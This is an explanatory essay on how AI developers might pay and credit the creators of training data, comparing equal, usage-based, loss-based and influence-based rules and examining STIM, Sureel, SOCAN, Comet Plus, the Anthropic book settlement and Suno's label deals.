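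Brinsa's main objection is the cost of proof. In Gans's model, everyone learns each creator's loss once the AI is in use, so nobody hires experts or abandons a valid claim. In practice, a novelist who would have to pay an expert \$20,000 to recover \$12,000 has no reason to sue. Gans admits that smaller creators may struggle to collect what developers owe them. Unpaid claims would also undermine the economic argument, since creators would stop expecting compensation and developers would have less reason to prevent harmful outputs. Creators who sue jointly could share the cost of experts, and a group's average loss is easier to prove than an individual's.

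Timing is another weakness. Gans has also offered his argument to the court hearing the copyright cases against OpenAI, as a way to assess market harm under fair use. If courts ruled that training is fair use and Congress never created the new remedy, creators would lose their existing claim over training and get nothing in return. Brinsa doesn't suggest that Gans wants this result, but a creator considering the proposal would have good reason to insist that the remedy be in place before courts rule that training is fair use.

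### Data dividends

Proposals to pay people for their data extend beyond copyright. In 2019 California's governor called for a "data dividend" that would let consumers share in the wealth created from their data. Vincent and Hecht (2023), in *Sharing the Winnings of AI with Data Dividends*, point out that this could mean estimating the value created by all Californians together or by each person. They simulated the individual version with Beta Shapley under different definitions of value and found that seemingly minor design choices could seriously change the distribution of payments.

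Paying by individual value can widen inequality because influence is often concentrated in a small part of the data. Vincent and Hecht cite the influence estimates of Grosse and colleagues, in which rare sequences of text accounted for much of the total. If the people who supplied the most valuable data are already well off, most of the dividend goes to them.

Suppose 100 people share \$1 million, and the second most valuable contributor's data is worth half as much as the first's, the third's a third as much, and so on. The top contributor receives about \$193,000, the person in 50th place \$3,900 and the person in last place \$1,900. Now suppose they form ten random coalitions of ten. The developer pays each coalition the sum of its members' values, and the members split the money equally. Members of the top contributor's coalition get about \$26,600 each on average, and the other 90 people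 get about \$8,200 each on average.

Coalitions also make valuation less work, because there are ten coalitions to value instead of 100 contributors. Vincent and Hecht add that coalitions make the recipients responsible for the outcome, rather than a central designer, because the recipients decide how to divide their own money. In the example, however, the top contributor loses about \$166,000 by joining. That contributor would stay out, demand a larger share or form a coalition with other valuable contributors, and the inequality would return. Equal coalitions are therefore most likely to last if membership is compulsory, or if bargaining together raises the pool enough to compensate the top contributors.

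There is also a reasonable case for individual valuation, because a fixed payment for every restaurant review or picture posted online would attract spam, while payment by value encourages people to supply something useful. Vincent and Hecht observe that even a spam filter is a basic form of valuation, since it rejects some contributions as worthless. Equal payment to all Californians likewise gives every resident a value of one and everyone else a value of zero. This avoids noisy estimates of merit, but someone still has to justify excluding everyone else.

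### What each rule has to measure

The rules differ in what somebody has to find out before paying anyone:

| Rule of division | What someone must measure | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Which people or works are eligible | Fake accounts, missing owners |
| Usage-based | Recorded uses of each work | Incomplete records, uses unrelated to training |
| Loss-based | Actual profits and profits without the AI | Other causes of lost sales |
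| Influence-based | How the model would behave without the work | Seeds, checkpoints, choice of method |

An auditor can check the facts behind equal and usage-based payments in records, but loss and influence both depend on worlds that nobody observes.

Usage is harder to define for training than for streaming, because a customer who plays a generated song isn't playing any particular training work. A system that retrieves web pages to answer a question can log each page, so usage is a practical basis for payment there. For training, a developer could count the words or minutes of each work it used. The count is easy to verify, but paying by it would give a 100,000-word novel 100 times as much as a 1,000-word poem and would reward anyone who submitted duplicates. A collecting society could instead use streams or book loans as a proxy, which would reward popularity with human audiences.

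The creators who lose the most income to an AI model are not always those who influence it most. Volunteers who write an encyclopaedia may have a large influence on a language model but have no profits from their articles to lose. An illustrator may lose most of her clients to an image generator that would have been just as good without her pictures. More precise measurement would not settle whom to pay, because a law meant to keep professional creators in business should pay the illustrator, while a law meant to reward contributions to the model should pay the volunteers.

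Measured influence may be more useful for crediting creators than for paying them. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) argue that blanket licences can meet some of creators' financial goals without detailed attribution, but that social rewards, such as a reputation for expertise, depend heavily on it. A collecting society could therefore pay creators by a simple rule and use attribution only to name likely sources.

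## Licences, settlements and payouts in use

Rights holders and AI companies have started to use both influence-based and simpler rules for paying creators. A Swedish licence for AI music is designed to pay songwriters partly by measured influence, while Anthropic's \$1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers allots the same amount to every claimed book. The influence-based music schemes are new, and their announcements don't yet report any payments to creators.

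### STIM's licence in Sweden

STIM, a collecting society for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, launched its AI licence in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose users make covers and AI-generated songs, according to STIM's launch statement (CISAC, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*). Gozzi's *STIM and GenAI Licensing* (2025), a presentation by the society's head of business development, lists three payments: a fixed fee each time a developer trains a model, a share of the AI service's revenue, and a share of what the generated music earns elsewhere. Gozzi told Euronews (2025) that rights holders would earn more as demand for a service grew.

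STIM divides the money for training equally among all licensed works. The money for generated music is meant to go to the works that influenced it, but where attribution isn't reliable enough, STIM will instead divide that money according to how the service used the works in training.

Suppose 1,000 works share \$100,000 equally for training and another \$100,000 according to attribution for generated music. Each work gets \$100 for training. A work with an attribution share of 0.2% gets another \$200, for a total of \$300. If a different training run halved its attribution share, the total would fall to \$200, a drop of a third instead of a half. The equal payment limits the effect of noise on income, as the fixed fee does in Zhang and colleagues' model.

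The equal payment fits less well with STIM's principle. In explaining why the licence covers more than training, STIM argues that rights holders should receive compensation in proportion to their works' contribution. An equal split pays the same for every song, regardless of how much the model depends on it.

STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested" and initially requires monthly analyses from licensees so that it can evaluate the technology. Gozzi's presentation describes the purpose of attribution as transparency and reporting, so the scores may not yet have determined anyone's pay.

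Monthly reports on one model can show whether its scores stay steady, but not whether the model would have been different without a given song. The pilot would be a good place to test this because its repertoire is small enough that somebody could probably afford to retrain the model several times without some of the works. It includes only works whose owners STIM asked individually, with recordings from rights holders in its music-subscription subsidiary, Cora Music. STIM's *License for AI services* also requires a new licence whenever a developer retrains its model. If two versions used the same works, STIM could compare their scores. The published terms require an approved provider to report which works influenced the output and to what extent, but they set no limit on the error in those reports.

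Since June 2026, STIM has managed its members' AI rights unless they opt out, but creators must approve each work before it enters an AI licence (STIM (2026)). One creator's decision can therefore change another's pay. In the three-creator example, A's leave-one-out value is zero if near-duplicate B takes part, but 60 points if B declines.

### How Sureel calculates influence

STIM's preferred attribution provider is Sureel. According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers have to build Sureel's technology into the training process, where it learns "static attribution vectors". These help determine what percentage of an output to credit to each training work.

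A patent abstract that uses the same term, *Model-Based Attribution*, describes a system that selects a creator, trains a model on some of that creator's works, adds up the works' influence during training and records the total in a vector. When the finished model generates something, the system uses the vector to help decide whom to pay.

If payments depended only on a fixed vector, the same musicians would be paid whether a model trained on jazz and metal produced a jazz song or a metal song. Sureel's integrated option for image generators addresses this by also analysing how the model processes each prompt. On an undated test version of its website, Sureel claims the combination lets it "precisely calculate" each artist's influence.

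Deng and colleagues found that, even for a single run, influence estimates that follow a model through training can be far from the results of exact reruns.

Another test page describes a lighter option, in which Sureel encodes the training images with the model, then uses those encodings, the prompt and the generated image to give every creator in the dataset a percentage. This seems closer to similarity search, which predicted the effects of retraining very poorly in *Computational Copyright*. A contract that requires only "attribution by Sureel" could therefore mean either of two quite different measurements. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that STIM's licence uses the integrated kind, in which case the licence can't divide money from models already trained without Sureel.

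### Warner's purchase of Sureel

STIM's launch statement described the attribution technology its licence requires as "neutral, third-party". On 10 June 2026, Warner Music Group announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner said that Sureel would continue as a standalone platform for the wider industry and that its registry held millions of music assets.

Warner also owns music that can compete with other people's for the same pool of money. If a licence had a \$10 million pool, raising the share of Warner's catalogue from 30% to 31% would take \$100,000 from the other payees. Diehl and Wilson's work shows that a defensible choice of utility function could easily cause a change of that size. There is no evidence that Warner has influenced any scores, and Sureel would lose customers if they stopped trusting it. But the conflict of interest remains even if Sureel operates as a standalone platform.

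An independent auditor with access to the model and the training records could recalculate the scores and test other settings. In its announcement, Warner promises audit and compliance reports from Sureel but mentions no outside audit of Sureel itself and gives no error rates. Because STIM decides which attribution providers to approve, it could make such an audit a condition of approval.

Less than six weeks later, Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution announced a partnership. Symphonic distributes music for independent artists and labels, who can now choose to add their work to Sureel's licensed datasets. Sureel is supposed to ensure that payments are "tied to measurable contribution". An independent musician with a small catalogue could be paid very little, because their influence may be real but too small to measure. The announcement gives no royalty rate, error rate or rule for contributions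 too small to detect.

### SOCAN's partnership with Musical AI

SOCAN, the Canadian collecting society for songwriters, composers and publishers, has approved Musical AI as a technology partner for attribution. According to Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), the partners are still exploring how to record consent, measure influence and report it, and have not yet created a royalty system.

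Musical AI analyses each output to identify the licensed works that influenced it. It assesses recordings and compositions separately, which is useful because different people often own them. A generated song might take its melody from one composer's work and its drum sound from someone else's recording. SOCAN represents composers, so it needs a score for the melody, and a single score for the whole track would be of little use to it.

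Hypebot compares the intended report to a split sheet, which records the percentage of a song each co-writer owns. But co-writers negotiate those percentages, so 50% is correct if that is what they agreed. Musical AI's percentages are supposed to describe what happened inside a model, so they can be wrong even if everyone agrees to them.

### Payments to publishers

Publishers can earn money both from their influence on a model and from the use of their pages in individual answers. In *Attribution in the Age of AI* (July 2026), Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences, described three services that take different approaches.

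ProRata bases licensing and payment on attribution but has not published its methods, so Creative Commons finds it hard to tell what the company is doing or how accurate its attribution is. Perplexity's Comet Plus pays participating publishers when somebody visits their content, an answer cites it or an AI agent acts on it. Parallel's Index uses Shapley values to estimate what content is worth to AI agents.

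Comet Plus is the easiest of the three to audit, because a publisher could compare the payment with a log of visits and citations. The log wouldn't show whether a cited page changed the answer, but the payment doesn't depend on that.

| Scheme | What it measures | Who measures it | Stage of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIM | Influence on generated music | Sureel or another approved provider | Pilot licence; attribution still under evaluation |
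| Symphonic | "Measurable contribution" | Sureel | Partnership announced, no payouts reported |
| SOCAN | Influence on outputs, separately for recordings and compositions | Musical AI | No royalty system yet |
| ProRata | Unpublished | ProRata | Attribution used for payment |
| Comet Plus | Visits, citations and agents' actions | Perplexity | Pays participating publishers |

The announcements from STIM, Warner and Symphonic, like Hypebot's account of the SOCAN partnership, include no error rates or tests with repeated training runs. The deals do show that some rights holders and developers will accept payment by attribution.

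A deal can run smoothly even if its scores are meaningless. Suppose a provider accidentally shuffled the percentages among the works every month. The payments would still add up to the pool, and a songwriter who received \$12 in January and \$31 in February would have no way to notice the error. Scoring the same song twice would reveal a random shuffle, but a method that consistently credited the wrong works would pass that check. To detect such a method, somebody would have to retrain the model without some of the works and compare the results with the scores.

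### Equal payments in the Anthropic settlement

The largest payout so far is not based on measured influence. On 20 July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved Anthropic's \$1.5 billion settlement over books the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). By April, rights holders had claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 eligible works. Every claimed work gets the same amount, regardless of its popularity.

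Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes Courtney Milan's calculation of \$3,127 per claimed work, after subtracting about \$122 million in legal fees and other costs. If rights holders had claimed every eligible work, the figure would have been about \$2,855. The unclaimed works add about \$272 to the payment for each claimed work, an increase unrelated to what any book contributed to a model.

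The settlement is weak evidence of what training on a book is worth. Anthropic is paying to settle claims about how it acquired and copied the books, and the authors keep any claims about the models' outputs. Associated Press' *Judge approves a \$1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the pirated copies as used to train Claude. However, Anthropic has represented that no part of either pirate library was in the training data of its commercially released language models, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of \$1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). If that is right, the pirated files had no direct influence on those models, although other copies of the same books might have, and a rule that paid for the files' influence on those models would have paid nothing.

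Most rights holders accepted the deal. Only 350 valid opt-outs arrived on time, covering 1,802 works, or about 0.4% of the total. Rejecting the deal meant giving up the payment and bringing their own case, so the other owners may have accepted it without thinking \$3,000 was the right price. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued.

Each work receives an equal amount, which is then divided among its owners. By default, the author and publisher of a non-educational book each get half if their contract is still in force. For educational works, the contract sets the percentages. A court-appointed special master settles disputes between owners of the same work, and those decisions are final.

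Writer Beware calls the 50-50 split somewhat arbitrary and says it follows a common contract term for money recovered in copyright suits. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 eligible titles, could collect about \$21 million at \$1,500 each. An author with one such title would get about \$1,500, but could get the whole \$3,000 if the rights had returned from the publisher before the settlement. Whether the rights have returned can therefore change an author's pay as much as doubling an attribution score would.

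Equal payments still take time to reach people. On 2 September 2026, Writer Beware reported that two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees and that a class member had appealed against the settlement itself, which could delay payments. Anthropic is also paying in instalments that run until September 2027.

### Label deals and the route to individual musicians

Suno, a music generator with more than two million paying subscribers, launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) names Warner, BMG and the music company Believe as partners. Suno trained the models from scratch, without data from Universal or Sony, and planned to retire its older models the same day. If payouts were based on measured influence, replacing the models would mean rescoring every payee at once.

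Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that the company's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to grow* (2026). The news reports do not give a formula for dividing that revenue, so it is unclear from them whether measured influence will play any part. Warner could use measured influence because it owns Sureel, but it could also divide the money by streams or in some other way.

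Measuring influence on Suno's v6 would be complicated because licensed music is only part of what shaped it. Suno also used data on its customers' preferences, which it collects by generating two versions of each song and recording which one the user prefers. If the model learns how to write choruses from a catalogue and which choruses people like from millions of users, anyone running a Shapley calculation has to decide whether to count those users as contributors. Leaving them out would credit their contribution to somebody else. Suno's chief product officer, Jack Brody, says it is wrong to think of the partnerships as a way to acquire training data, and that their purpose is to build new products with the industry. A licence fee may therefore partly pay for cooperation on those products, which an attribution score wouldn't measure.

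Germany's GEMA has a licence based on a share of revenue, like the scheme India's committee favours. On 31 July 2026, GEMA won a copyright case against Suno in Munich, which may help it negotiate such payments. It would still need a separate rule to divide the money among its members.

Individual musicians' pay also depends on their contracts with labels and publishers. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal and Warner for allegedly licensing its members' recordings for AI without paying or crediting them. The labels have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the existing labour agreement doesn't cover money from AI. The songwriter Tiffany Red, who wrote for Zendaya while signed to Universal, asked "where's my cut?" in Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

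Better attribution wouldn't settle that dispute. Suppose a recording's measured influence is worth \$1,000. The score doesn't determine how much should go to the singer, the drummer or the label. The performers would share \$200 if the label keeps 80%, or \$500 if it keeps half. The split in the contract could affect their pay more than a large error in the score.

AI licences can also reduce musicians' other income. Streaming services divide a pool of money by plays, so each play of a generated song reduces human musicians' share. STIM's licence addresses this by requiring developers to label generated music and ensure it doesn't reduce the pool for conventional music. Without such a condition, a songwriter might gain \$50 in AI royalties and lose \$80 from streaming.

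### Naming sources in deployed systems

Giving credit is much easier when an AI system looks up its sources while answering. Claude, for example, can split the material it retrieves into numbered chunks, mark which chunks support a claim and turn those marks into links. Its Citations feature can copy the supporting passages word for word. Models from the company Pleias write out supporting quotations themselves, which is more flexible but can introduce mistakes.

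Systems often fail to name their sources even when they could. Creative Commons cites research by the AI Disclosures Project in which more than 30% of responses from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution. In June 2026, the UK's competition authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately and to explain its methods to users.

A citation gives the reader a place to check a claim, but the model may have got the claim elsewhere. If somebody asks for the capital of Australia, for example, the system might find a travel website and cite it for "Canberra". The model very probably learned the answer in training and would have given it without the website. The link is still useful to the reader, but paying for each citation would reward the website for an answer it probably didn't cause.

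Developers can test whether a retrieved page mattered by removing it and generating the answer again. They can repeat this several times to average out random differences in wording. Testing every passage separately could take hundreds of reruns. AttriBoT needs fewer because it removes large blocks first, then tests the passages inside the blocks that mattered. If only one of 256 passages mattered, a system could test 16 blocks of 16 and then the 16 passages in the important block, using 32 reruns instead of 256. Another method, ContextCite, removes random subsets of the sources and uses the results to estimate each source's effect.

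Training leaves no comparable list of sources for each answer. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that a trained model doesn't draw directly on its training data, and that the same information may have appeared in many places. Creative Commons' July article adds that estimates of training influence can be fairly accurate for small, simple models but quickly become unreliable as models grow.

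Even a perfect estimate of influence might not identify which creator to credit. A developer may know only the web address of a training document, and one page can contain an article by one person, comments by another and a photograph by a third.

In *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), Creative Commons rejects the claim that language models can't attribute their sources, and blames design choices instead. It wants attribution wherever existing systems make it technically possible, such as in retrieval. The design explanation is persuasive for missing names, because developers could keep authors' details attached to training files. It is less persuasive for influence, because complete records would show who wrote every file but not which files changed a particular answer.

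Developers can credit training data by publishing the datasets or websites they used, without estimating influence. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training content for general-purpose models. A list of millions of web addresses would mean little to most readers, but a writer could search it for her own work. Unlike influence estimates, the list wouldn't change with the random seed.
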